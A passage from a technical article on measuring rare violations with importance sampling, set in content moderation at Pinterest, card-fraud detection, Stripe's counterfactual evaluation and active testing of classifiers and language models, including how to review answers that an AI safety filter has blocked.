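The raw score is often not calibrated. Liu notes that developers commonly train classifiers on data with extra positive examples, which distorts the scores. The remedy is to estimate the risk at each score from past labels, weighted to undo the way they were sampled, and then take the square root of that estimate. Liu suggests either grouping the scores or fitting a smooth curve. A curve can also extrapolate to low scores at which nobody has yet found a violation.

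### Pinterest's simulation

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ on 300,000 simulated Pins, of which 0.5% broke the rules. Most Pins had between one and ten views, while a few had very many. Violating Pins tended to get high scores and harmless ones low scores. For each value of γ, the researchers drew 500 samples of 10,000 Pins and measured how much the estimates varied.

Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Sampling by views alone (γ = 0) would have needed roughly 3.4 times as many labels for the same precision. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled Pins were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

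These results don't contradict the square-root rule, because the simulated score is far from calibrated. The simulated distributions imply a risk of about 0.001% at a score of 0.2, 0.5% at 0.5 and 72% at 0.8. The rule would sample a Pin scoring 0.5 about 23 times as heavily as an equally popular one scoring 0.2, whereas γ = 1 samples it only 2.5 times as heavily. A power above ½ should therefore do better, as it did. The best power could be different for a platform with a different score.

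The failure at γ = 4 comes mostly from the denominator, which is the estimated total views. Harmless Pins with scores near zero get enormous weights, so the estimate is inflated when one of them enters the sample. Pinterest has the real total in its logs. If the simulation had divided by that total, the interval at γ = 4 should have been about 55% narrower than at γ = 1 instead of 2.9 times as wide. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, which describes a related Pinterest system, divides by logged views.

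Even so, a power of 4 would be too risky in practice. Almost none of the simulated violations had very low scores, so the simulation barely tests what happens when a filter misses a fifth of violations. Violations were also 50 times as common in the simulation as in the invented population, where the rate was 1 in 10,000.

### Effective sample size

Pinterest's dashboards also show the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted units that would give the same precision as a weighted sample. The usual formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is

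ESS = (Σa)² / Σa²

where a is the weight of each labelled unit in the estimate. If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the result is 199²/10,099, or 3.9. One large weight has reduced a hundred labels to the equivalent of four.

The formula assumes that every observation has variance σ² and that the weights are fixed, in which case the variance of the weighted average is σ² × Σa²/(Σa)², or σ²/ESS. In importance sampling, however, the weights depend on features that predict the outcome. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises the formula because it ignores the quantity being estimated and can never exceed the number of draws, even though a good importance sample gives a more precise estimate than the same number of draws from the target distribution. In the paper's rare-event example, all the weights are equal, so the effective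 sample size stays at its maximum while the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

Kish's effective sample size (ESS) can be misleading. In the invented population, it is 5,000 for the simple random sample and only about 4,250 for γ = ½, although the γ = ½ design is as precise as 17,500 random labels. In Pinterest's simulation, the ESS at γ = 1 was 43% of the number of draws. Pinterest's planning formula, which puts half the width of the interval at 1.96 × √(θ/ESS), would therefore give an interval about 50% wider than with views alone, but the actual interval was 46% narrower. Pinterest requires a minimum ESS when setting up a new metric, which could rule out the more precise design.

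Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the quantity being measured. For a rare violation, this means applying the formula only to the violations found. The result is more relevant, but it can't account for violations the sample missed. With γ = 1 in the invented population, a typical sample has 32 violations, all with the same weight, so the revised formula gives 32. That suggests a relative error of 18%, when the true figure is 141%. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) warns more generally that the variance observed in a sample is an unreliable sign that importance sampling has converged.

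### Floors and stale scores

The floor ε keeps Pins with scores near zero in the draw, since no weight can correct for an item that had no chance of selection. But a tiny floor gives little protection. In the simulation, ε was one in a million and the average score was about 0.2, so a Pin with a score of zero would have had about 1/200,000 of the chance of selection it would have in a sample based on views alone. If it were drawn and were a violation, it would count about 200,000 times as much as in that sample.

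A more useful floor reserves part of the budget for draws that ignore the score. Liu describes this as a defensive mixture:

q = λ × (share of views) + (1 − λ) × (score-based chance)

No item can then get more than 1/λ times the weight it would have in a sample based on views alone. Liu suggests setting λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In the invented population, setting λ = 0.2 reduces the relative standard error of the γ = 2 design from about 2,500% to 142%.

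Scores also become less accurate as content changes or people learn to evade the classifier. This does not bias the estimator, however badly the score predicts violations, because the program weights each sampled Pin using its known chance of selection. But the estimate becomes less precise because more of the sampled Pins are harmless.

Dobi and colleagues simulated drift by making the scores of violating and harmless Pins more alike. The average error stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 1.2% under moderate drift and 0.8% under severe drift. The effective sample size did not fall, and rose slightly under severe drift, which is why Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found. When it updates the scoring model, it runs the measurement with both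 the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree.

Drift can be more harmful when a new kind of violation gets very low scores, which the simulation didn't cover. Suppose such violations make up 0.05% of views and score 0.01, while the average score is 0.2. A sample of 10,000 based on views would contain five of them on average, but with γ = 1 it would contain 0.25. The estimator would still be unbiased, but 78% of daily samples would contain none of these violations, and each one sampled would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate, four times their true contribution.

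### Cheaper labels and the set that checks them

Pinterest's typical budgets for the three policy areas are 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 labels a day. The smallest changes it can reliably detect between two weekly averages are 6.0%, 6.5% and 5.0% of the rate, respectively. By Pinterest's rule of thumb, detecting a 6% change between weekly averages requires a daily standard error of about 4% of the rate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a simple random sample would need about 6 million labels a day to reach that standard error.

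Language models make these budgets affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that using them made labelling about 15 times faster and over 10 times cheaper than with human reviewers alone, at comparable quality. Ten times as many labels reduce the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. In the invented population, if the labels were correct, using 50,000 instead of 5,000 would cut the relative standard error at γ = ½ from 76% to 24%.

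Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report different savings in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*: over 30 times cheaper and 10 times faster than taking the majority verdict of three people. Pinterest tests both people and models against an expert-labelled reference set, which it calls the Golden Set. The set for adult content balances violating and harmless items, and is meant to cover as many kinds of image as possible. A program measures coverage by sorting images into 256 clusters and counting how many clusters the set includes images from. A separate model estimates how closely each candidate resembles items already in the set, and experts label the candidates that resemble them least.

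Such a set is useful for comparing labellers but can't show how common violations are, because Pinterest picks unusual and difficult items for it. In the more recent tests by Dobi and colleagues, a majority vote of three language models did almost as well as a single trained reviewer who was not an expert. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are real violations, was 1.8 points lower in one policy area and 0.6 points lower in another. A majority vote of three human reviewers scored about three points higher than the single reviewer.

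Pinterest tests the model on items newly added to the reference set to check whether it still performs well as content changes. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. The results should be the same, so a difference points to a technical fault. When the rules change, experts relabel the set to see which labels change.

### Reusing the labels for A/B tests

An A/B test shows different versions of a product to separate groups of users, called arms. Pinterest runs hundreds of these tests at once, and labelling a fresh sample for every arm every day would take on the order of a billion labels a year for each category. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* describes a surrogate that needs no extra labels for each arm. Pinterest uses its daily labelled sample to estimate the violation rate in each range, or bucket, of scores. For each arm, it then needs only the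 share of views in each bucket, which it gets from its logs.

Suppose 0.1% of views in a low-score bucket and 20% in a high-score bucket are violations. If one arm has 2% of its views in the high bucket, its estimated rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 0.50%. If a new filter reduces the high bucket's share to 1.5%, the estimate falls to about 0.40%, without any new labels.

This is also a good reason to use γ = 1, even where ½ would measure the overall rate more precisely. When Pinterest sampled by views alone, about 80% of the sample fell in the lowest of ten score buckets, and each of the other nine had only about 2%. Multiplying views by the score gave every bucket at least 7%, enough to estimate a rate in each.

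The surrogate covers about 100 experiments and 250 arms a day. In about 300 checks, its 95% interval contained the estimate from fresh labels 92% of the time. The two methods agreed less closely on the size of a change. In one test of two filters, fresh labels showed reductions of 19% and 24% in the targeted categories, while the surrogate showed 27% and 36%.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes a given score corresponds to the same rate everywhere. The paper warns that AI-generated images could be more common in art than in home decoration at the same score. The method would also miss a change that produced more violations without raising their scores. Another experiment found a fall of about 4% that was consistent across days, although a single comparison of fresh labels could not distinguish it from chance. But every day's figure used the same bucket rates, so the consistency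 shows that the mix of scores changed and does not independently confirm that violations fell.

### Groups or a continuous score

Sampling by a continuous score is most useful when the score separates levels of risk that a simple filter lumps together. In the invented population, suppose the score divided the flagged conversations into a group of 10,000 with 600 dangerous ones and a group of 90,000 with 200. With the labels divided between groups in the best way, the relative standard error would fall only from 76% to 72%, because most of the error comes from the unflagged conversations. If the score instead picked out a tenth of the unflagged conversations, and that tenth contained 180 of the 200 dangerous ones among them, the error would fall to 50%.

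Three groups would be enough to get that improvement, and Liu points out that large groups are also less sensitive to changes in the classifier. Continuous weights matter more for Pinterest because views per Pin vary enormously, so a few groups would have to combine Pins with very different view counts. A developer estimating a rate per conversation doesn't have this problem, because each conversation counts once. *Unequal probability sampling* adds that survey designers usually prefer stratification when a survey has several purposes, because selection probabilities that suit one quantity can be bad for another.

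Post-stratification combines these methods. It draws items by score but estimates the rate separately within each score group, dividing by the number of labels the group received instead of the number expected. It then weights each group's rate by the group's known share of views. This helps when some labels are missing. If reviewers check the highest-scoring videos first, the missing verdicts will mostly be for low-scoring ones, and averaging the labels that have arrived can bias the ordinary estimate. Post-stratification removes that bias if, among items with the same score, violations are no more likely than harmless items to lack a verdict. Liu warns that this condition can fail when violations take longer to confirm, and advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

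## Card fraud, where only the checked cases get labels

Pinterest labels a random sample of items, but a card company has much less choice, because most of its labels come from investigators who pick suspicious payments and from customers who complain. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes this process at a company that screens European card payments. Simple rules first block payments that look clearly fraudulent, and nobody learns whether those payments really were fraud. A classifier then scores the rest, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, which gives a few labels quickly. Other frauds surface only when a cardholder disputes an unfamiliar charge, sometimes weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, the company records it as genuine.

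Some payments recorded as genuine are undetected frauds. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats every unconfirmed case as unlabelled instead of harmless. If a share η of frauds goes unrecorded, the confirmed rate is (1 − η) times the true rate. A confirmed rate of 0.1% could mean that the company found every fraud, or that the true rate is 0.2% and it missed half. The method assumes that η is the same for every fraud, which is doubtful when investigators start with the payments that look most suspicious.

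AI systems that analyse such records can inherit the problem. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of 308 couriers were stealing orders. It counted earlier couriers as thieves if the company's risk engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. Its model reached an AUC of 0.932, meaning that a courier with the "thief" label scored higher than one without it about 93% of the time. But the history was "reliable in one direction only", so a high score against it is weak evidence that the model could find thieves. (The prompt had recommended these labels.)

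### What investigators' feedback can teach

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how much the source of the labels matters. They had 21.8 million payments from 2013, of which 0.19% were frauds, and 54.8 million from 2014–2015, of which 0.24% were. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. Each day they retrained several classifiers on different sets of labels. On the later data, the results were:

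| Labels used for training | Share of the 100 checked cards with fraud | AUC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' feedback only | 32% | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 25% | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled | 25% | 0.91 |
| Both, in two classifiers with averaged scores | 37% | 0.94 |
| Every recent payment, labelled at once (unrealistic) | 30% | 0.96 |

The classifier trained on feedback was good at choosing which cards to check but the worst at ranking payments in general, because its training data included few ordinary ones. The fraud rate in the feedback also doesn't indicate the rate among all payments. With the best classifier, 77% of the riskiest payments were frauds, over 300 times the overall rate.

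The researchers also tried to correct the feedback by giving more weight to payments that were unlikely to be selected. This made the alerts worse, with fraud on 26% of the checked cards compared with 32% without weights, although the weighted version also used a different kind of random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees). They think the weighting failed because it reduced the influence of the payments most likely to be fraudulent, which matter most when choosing 100 cards to check.

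That result doesn't count against using inverse-probability weights to estimate a rate, which is a different task. However, those weights can't help when investigators always take the top of the list, because everything below it has no chance of selection. Random checks would solve this, but Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues wrote in an earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), that asking investigators to check many possibly uninteresting payments would not be acceptable.

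Always checking the cases most likely to be fraud can also leave a model permanently wrong. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated insurance claims with two features, each between 0 and 1 and each with a true weight of 1. An insurer that always investigated the claim most likely to be fraudulent picked one with both features at 1 every time. Such claims reveal only the sum of the two weights, so after 1,000 investigations the estimates had settled on wrong values. Choosing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted risk, recovered the true weights. The simulation is a poor match for rare fraud, since every claim had at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent, but claims with both features at 1 would still reveal only the sum if fraud were rarer.

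### Labels that arrive late

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that card issuers set a deadline for disputes, so a company that waits long enough gets all the disputes it will ever get. By then the labels describe an earlier period. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simulated sudden change by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. The share of checked cards that had fraud fell by 12.5% from the first month to the second when the classifier used only delayed labels, and by 7.7% when it also used recent feedback.

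Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when old labels are good enough to let a program approve payments automatically. The proposed rule permits this only if random audits with known outcomes show that the fraud rate among approved payments is below a limit. Deng proves that no such rule can guarantee the current rate without an assumption about how the rate changes over time, because the payments still awaiting labels could all be genuine or all be fraudulent without changing anything the company has observed so far.

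Deng tested the rule on a widely used public dataset from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015). It contains 284,807 card payments from two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. With audits of 10% of payments and a limit of 0.1%, a guarantee was available 25.4% of the time if labels arrived at once, but only 2.9% if they took seven hours. Real disputes take weeks, a delay that a two-day dataset can't reproduce.

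The amount of change to assume is also hard to choose. Deng simulated cases in which the current risk was 5% above the limit. A rule that assumed no change wrongly approved automation in up to 99.96% of them. Allowing for the true amount of change cut this to about 4%. Allowing for 1.5 times the true amount made wrong approvals very rare, but the share of safe cases the rule recognised fell from 29.5% to 1.2%.

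### Why a balanced test set misleads

Fraud is so rare that developers often test detectors on data with a much larger share of frauds. This can make a detector look far better than it is. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real frauds, depends on the fraud rate π as well as on its recall r and false positive rate f:

Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Consider a detector that catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine payments.

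| Fraud rate | Frauds caught per million payments | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 400,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 0.172% (public card dataset) | 1,376 | 998 | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Precision falls because there are fewer frauds to catch, while the number of false alarms stays high. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues saw this effect in real data, where alerts were most precise in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards.

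If the developer removed genuine payments at random, recall and the false positive rate stay the same on average, and the formula gives the precision at any other fraud rate. But a balanced set has too few genuine payments to measure a low false positive rate well. A set with the public dataset's 492 frauds and 492 random genuine payments would produce half a false alarm on average, and 61% of such sets would produce none. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 492 genuine payments is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, precision would be 19% on the full card dataset and 1.3% at a fraud rate of 1 in 10,000. A test set for a rare behaviour therefore needs many more harmless items than dangerous ones, even if the developer knows exactly how it was built.

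### Restoring the probabilities

Developers also discard genuine payments when training a classifier, which is called undersampling. It can improve the ranking of cases, but it inflates the predicted probabilities. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive a correction. Suppose the developer keeps every fraud and a random share β of the genuine payments. For any type of payment, the odds of fraud (frauds divided by genuine payments) are then 1/β times as high as before. To undo this, one multiplies the classifier's odds by β. If p_s is the probability it gives after undersampling, the corrected probability is

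p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1).

Balancing the public dataset means keeping 492 of its 284,315 genuine payments, so β is about 0.00173. A predicted fraud probability of 50% then corresponds to a real probability of only 0.17%, the dataset's overall fraud rate. A prediction of 90% becomes 1.5%, 99% becomes 15%, and 99.9% becomes 63%.

The correction requires that the chance of discarding a payment depends only on whether it is fraudulent. If the developer keeps suspicious-looking genuine payments more often than other genuine ones, a single β no longer works. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) adds that the formula corrects for the missing payments but not for errors in the classifier.

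The conversion can enlarge those errors. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) trained two random forests on the same simulated data with β = 0.03. Their highest predictions were similar, at 0.984 and 0.952, but the formula turned these into 0.649 and 0.373. In real data on Canadian wildfires, where only 0.06% of the training records contained a fire, the corrected forecasts of the total number of fires differed by more than 40% depending on technical settings that should have made no difference. Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that again takes many labels from the real population, so adding up corrected probabilities doesn't avoid the labelling needed to estimate the rate.

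### Letting some blocked payments through

Neither formula helps with payments that the company blocked, because those payments have no labels. This is a serious problem for Stripe, which blocks payments automatically. About 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a model that looked good in tests and began blocking payments. A year later, a new model built the same way looked much worse. Fraudsters had probably changed their methods somewhat, but Manapat attributes the drop mainly to the first model's blocking, which had changed the data.

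Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked and wait about 60 days for disputes. In Manapat's example, the model scores a million payments and would block 100,000 of them. Stripe releases 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Stripe weights each released payment to represent 20 that the model would block, so the model would have stopped about 80,000 frauds. Customers also dispute 10,000 of the payments that the model approved. The estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%, and the estimated precision is 80,000 out of 100,000, or 80%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

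In a refined version, the chance of release falls as the risk score rises. Stripe records this chance for every payment and weights each outcome by its inverse. The same records can then test a rule that Stripe has never used. Manapat illustrates this with four payments whose outcomes Stripe observed:

| Score | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | genuine |
| 45 | 1 | fraud |
| between 50 and 62 | 4 | genuine |
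| 65 | 5 | fraud |

Blocking every payment that scores above 50 would stop a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision would be 56%. Blocking only payments that score above 62 would raise precision to 100%. Recall would be 5 out of 6 either way. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the calculation is the same with millions.

### What the information costs

The merchant normally bears the cost of each released fraud, so a company that releases frauds on purpose is spending its customers' money unless it pays them back. Manapat suggests a fixed budget, such as $10,000 a month.

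To see what such a budget buys, suppose the invented population consists of 10 million payments, 1,000 of them frauds, and the detector with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate decides what to block. It would block about 10,800 payments, including 800 frauds. Each of those frauds adds (1 − q)/q to the variance of the estimated total if its chance of release is q. If customers dispute every fraud that goes through and each costs $100, the results are:

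| Share of blocked payments released | Frauds let through | Cost | Relative standard error of total fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | $800 | 28% |
| 5% | 40 | $4,000 | 12% |
| 20% | 160 | $16,000 | 6% |

Halving the error costs about four times as much. At 5%, about 500 genuine customers also benefit, because they can make purchases the company would have refused. Even the cheapest row has a much smaller error than the 76% that stratified sampling gave with 5,000 labels and a filter that caught the same 800 cases, because customers check the other 10 million payments for free.

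Manapat prefers to release few high-scoring payments because their outcome is almost certain, but this doesn't help if the only aim is to count frauds with these weights. A released fraud of a given size costs the company the same and provides the same information at every score, so an equal chance of release is best. Lowering the chance as the score rises does make sense if the company estimates the share of frauds separately in each score range, since a range that is almost all fraud adds little uncertainty. It also provides more data near the cut-off, where the company is most likely to change its rule. The size of the loss matters in either case. For counting frauds, the best chance of release is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, so a $10,000 payment should go through a tenth as often as a $100 one.

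Estimates are unstable when the chance of release is very small. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over the previous 90 days, the figures jumped around. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 payments with the top score, each released payment counts as 10,000, and the estimate moves sharply whenever one enters or leaves the 90-day window.

The standard errors in the table also assume that frauds are independent, but a thief may try one card ten times in a row. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that 37.5% of frauds in the public dataset came within 60 seconds of the previous one. If the 492 frauds had arrived independently at a steady rate, the figure would have been about 16%. Because of such repeated attempts, Manapat recommends releasing or blocking each checkout session as a whole.

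### Blocked answers from an AI model

Many AI developers also run filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and these filters hide outcomes in a similar way. If a developer counts only the dangerous answers that reached users, a model that often produces such answers can look safe because the filter is good. The developer would not know what would happen if the filter failed or someone got around it. Training the next filter only on conversations that got through would repeat Stripe's mistake.

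Stripe's remedy is unacceptable when the harm is catastrophic. With the same detector and 10 million conversations, releasing 5% of the answers it blocks would deliver 40 dangerous ones. A payment company can estimate the loss from 40 frauds and refund it, but nobody can undo an attack with a biological weapon. Under the square-root rule, the best chance of release approaches zero as the possible loss grows.

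The developer often doesn't need to release anything to get a label. A payment is fraudulent if the cardholder didn't agree to it, which the payment record doesn't show. But whether an answer contains usable weapon instructions depends mostly on the answer itself, which the developer can keep and show to a reviewer. If the filter stopped the request before the model answered, the developer can generate an answer privately and review that.

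If reviewers labelled a random 1,000 of the 10,800 blocked conversations, they would find about 74 dangerous ones. The resulting estimate for all the blocked conversations would average 800, with a standard error of about 85, or 11%. No user would receive a dangerous answer because of the test.

For a chatbot with a filter, the delivered conversations are harder to measure than the blocked ones, which is the reverse of card fraud. A cardholder has a good reason to report a fraud, but someone who gets help with a weapon has a strong reason to keep quiet. The 200 dangerous conversations that the filter missed therefore get no labels from user reports, and even if the developer uses its other 4,000 labels on random delivered conversations, the relative standard error for the total is about 71%.

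Reviewing blocked outputs works less well for agents. If a filter stops an agent's first suspicious command, the developer cannot tell from the log whether the agent would have gone on to do damage or dropped the plan. The developer can let the agent continue in an isolated copy of its environment, but must then assume that it behaves there as it would have in the real one. A reviewer may also be unable to tell whether technical instructions would work, and usually cannot test them. For mild and reversible harms, such as rude answers, the developer can still reasonably release a small random sample of blocked answers and ask the users who received them what they thought.

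## Experiments on choosing test items as the labels arrive

Active learning, a popular way to train a classifier with fewer labels, picks the items the classifier is least sure about. The developer trains the classifier on a few labels, has people label the items with predicted probabilities closest to 50%, retrains it and repeats. The labelled items can make a misleading test set, because the share of dangerous items among them can be far from the true rate. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, looked at 15 highly cited papers that used active learning to train image classifiers. Only two mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

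### Two labels for ten conversations

In a hypothetical pool of ten conversations, A to J, only A and C are dangerous, so the true rate is 20%. A classifier is unsure about A and B and confident that the other eight are harmless, but it is wrong about C. A developer who can label only two conversations, and chooses the two the classifier is least certain about, labels A and B, finds that only A is dangerous, and estimates a rate of 50%.

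Weighting cannot correct that estimate, because C had no chance of being selected. Suppose the developer instead draws two conversations at random, giving A and B four times the chance of any other conversation. On the first draw, A and B each have a 4/16 chance and each of the others has a 1/16 chance. If A is drawn first, B's chance on the second draw rises to 4/12 and each of the others' to 1/12. Over all possible pairs of draws, the share of dangerous conversations in the sample averages 30%, still 1.5 times the true share.

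The bias is upward here because one of the two conversations with extra chances of being chosen was dangerous. The bias was also upward in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, because the items a model is least certain about tend to be the hard ones. But if the classifier had been confident that both dangerous conversations were harmless, the average would have been too low.

### The LURE correction

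Pinterest's inverse-probability weights don't fit this case as they stand. Each draw removes an item from the pool, and the labels so far may change the chances for the next draw. Farquhar and colleagues derived a correction for this, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

Estimated rate = (1/M) × Σ v_m L_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and m is a label's position in the order, from 1 to M. L_m is 1 if the m-th labelled item is dangerous and 0 if it is not. The probability of choosing that item at step m, when N − m + 1 items were still unlabelled, is q.

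The weight works because every draw gives an unbiased estimate of the number of dangerous items in the pool. That number is the count found earlier, which the developer knows exactly, plus the count among the remaining items. The developer can estimate the count among the remaining items as 1/q if the new item is dangerous and zero otherwise, which is right on average for the same reason as Horvitz and Thompson's estimator. Any average of the estimates from different draws is also unbiased, as long as each estimate's share of the average doesn't depend on the labels.

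A plain average of the estimates would count early items too heavily, because an item drawn first also appears in every later estimate. LURE gives later estimates larger shares, chosen so that v_m averages exactly 1 at every position. If all remaining items have the same chance of being drawn, the term in square brackets is zero and every weight is 1, as in a simple random sample.

In the ten-item example, A has q = 1/4 on the first draw, so its weight is 1 + (8/9) × (1/2.5 − 1), or 0.47. If the second conversation is harmless, the estimate is half this weight, or 23%.

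| First draw | Second draw | Plain average | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any harmless one | 50% | 23% |
| B | A | 50% | 17% |
| B | C | 50% | 67% |
| A | C | 100% | 90% |
| any harmless one | any harmless one | 0% | 0% |

Over all pairs, LURE averages exactly 20%. Its standard error is 26 percentage points, barely below the 27 points from labelling two items at random, because C is seldom drawn and gets a large weight when it is. If A and B had been the dangerous pair, the standard error would have been 13 points.

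Like Horvitz and Thompson's estimator, LURE is unbiased only if every item that could be dangerous has a chance above zero of being chosen. With LURE, each such item must have that chance at every step until it is chosen. If the design gives some items no chance, the estimate is on average too low by the number of dangerous items among them, divided by N.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to meet this condition. The developer can turn the classifier's scores into selection probabilities, or pick at random with a small probability ε and take the top-ranked item the rest of the time. The second way is bad for measuring a rare behaviour. Suppose the developer with 10 million conversations sets ε = 0.1 and otherwise takes the next flagged conversation from a fixed list. About 4,500 of the 5,000 labels go to conversations from the list. Some 36 of these are dangerous, but each adds at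 most about one to the estimated total, while a dangerous conversation from a random draw adds about 20,000. The relative standard error is about 440%, three times what it would be if all 5,000 conversations were chosen at random.

### Using a second model to pick the items

Ideally, each item's chance of being drawn would be proportional to its loss, the size of the tested model's error on that item. In the ten-item example, drawing only A or C, with equal chances, would give an estimate of exactly 20% from a single label. But this requires knowing the answers in advance. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) approximates the ideal chances with a surrogate, a second model that predicts each item's correct label. An item's chance is proportional to the loss that the surrogate's prediction implies for the tested model, so it is high where the two models disagree. The method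 also keeps every item's chance to at least a fifth of what it would be in a random draw, which limits the weights to about five.

They tested this on image classifiers, using standard datasets that were already fully labelled. In the larger experiments, the tested models were trained on 50,000 images, the pool had 1,000 test images and the surrogate was a group of five to ten similar networks. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, it needed about half as many.

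The choice of surrogate strongly affected the estimates. In a harder experiment, Kossen and colleagues used models trained on only 250 images. For one network, choosing items by the network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate for that network was a random forest, which needed less compute and was no more accurate, but made different mistakes.

These experiments estimated average loss, and in most of them the loss was a graded penalty that is largest for confident mistakes. For a yes-or-no label, the expected loss is the predicted risk, so drawing items in proportion to expected loss is the same as Pinterest's γ = 1 rule. When the label is uncertain, drawing in proportion to the square root of the risk is again better.

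In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) ran the tests that come closest to a rare behaviour. They estimated the F1 scores of classifiers on seven datasets, the most imbalanced of which had 3,381 negative items for every positive one. Another came from the public card-fraud data. Their method sorted items into 256 groups by classifier score and updated the predicted risk in each group as labels arrived. After 2,000 labels, it had the lowest or joint lowest squared error on six of the seven datasets.

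On a dataset of product listings with one matching pair for every 1,075 others, random and stratified sampling had squared errors at least ten times as large as the adaptive method's. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the stratified design gave each group labels in proportion to its size instead of using Neyman's rule. Where the classifier's initial scores were accurate, importance sampling with fixed probabilities did about as well, so updating them added little.

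### Language models and vanishing gains

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate, which they never retrained, was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, usually 50. They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and Google's small Gemma-3, all now old, on tasks that included judging the sentiment of film reviews and spotting hate speech. With budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32% compared with random sampling. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is equivalent to getting the same precision from about a third fewer labels.

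The gain shrank or disappeared for the most accurate model, the large Llama-2 with examples in its prompt. The table shows how its squared error changed, relative to random sampling, when a model of the same size served as the surrogate.

| Task | 100 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 51% lower | 44% lower |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% lower | 24% lower |
| Hate speech | 5% lower | 3% higher |
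| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 10% higher | 40% higher |
| Film reviews | 78% higher | 243% higher |

The experiment on film reviews failed because some labels were wrong. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% were mislabelled. The surrogate agreed with the tested model on such reviews, so the method was unlikely to select them and gave them a large weight when it did. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem. A developer looking for rare failures can't do this safely, because the same filter would remove real failures that the surrogate had missed.

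On hate speech, the tested model was wrong about 10% of the time, a thousand times the rate of 1 in 10,000 in the invented population. If the method barely helps on hate speech, its success on easier tasks is little reason to expect it to save labels when failures are so much rarer.

Written answers are harder still. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted LURE to them, and it failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They blame the individual weights, which become large where the surrogate misjudges the tested model. Their alternative goes back to strata, sorting the questions into five groups by how much the meaning varies across the surrogate's ten answers to each question. It then divides the labels among the groups using a flattened version of Neyman's rule.

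The method saved between 15% and 28% of the labels. In one test, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 served as the surrogate for the full model on graduate-level science questions, and 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 random ones. In another, the method cut the squared error by an average of 16%. Liu and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge of the variation in each group would have raised this only to 17%, so dividing the labels better among the groups could hardly have helped. Larger savings would need a surrogate that sorts the questions better.

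### Items for training and items for testing

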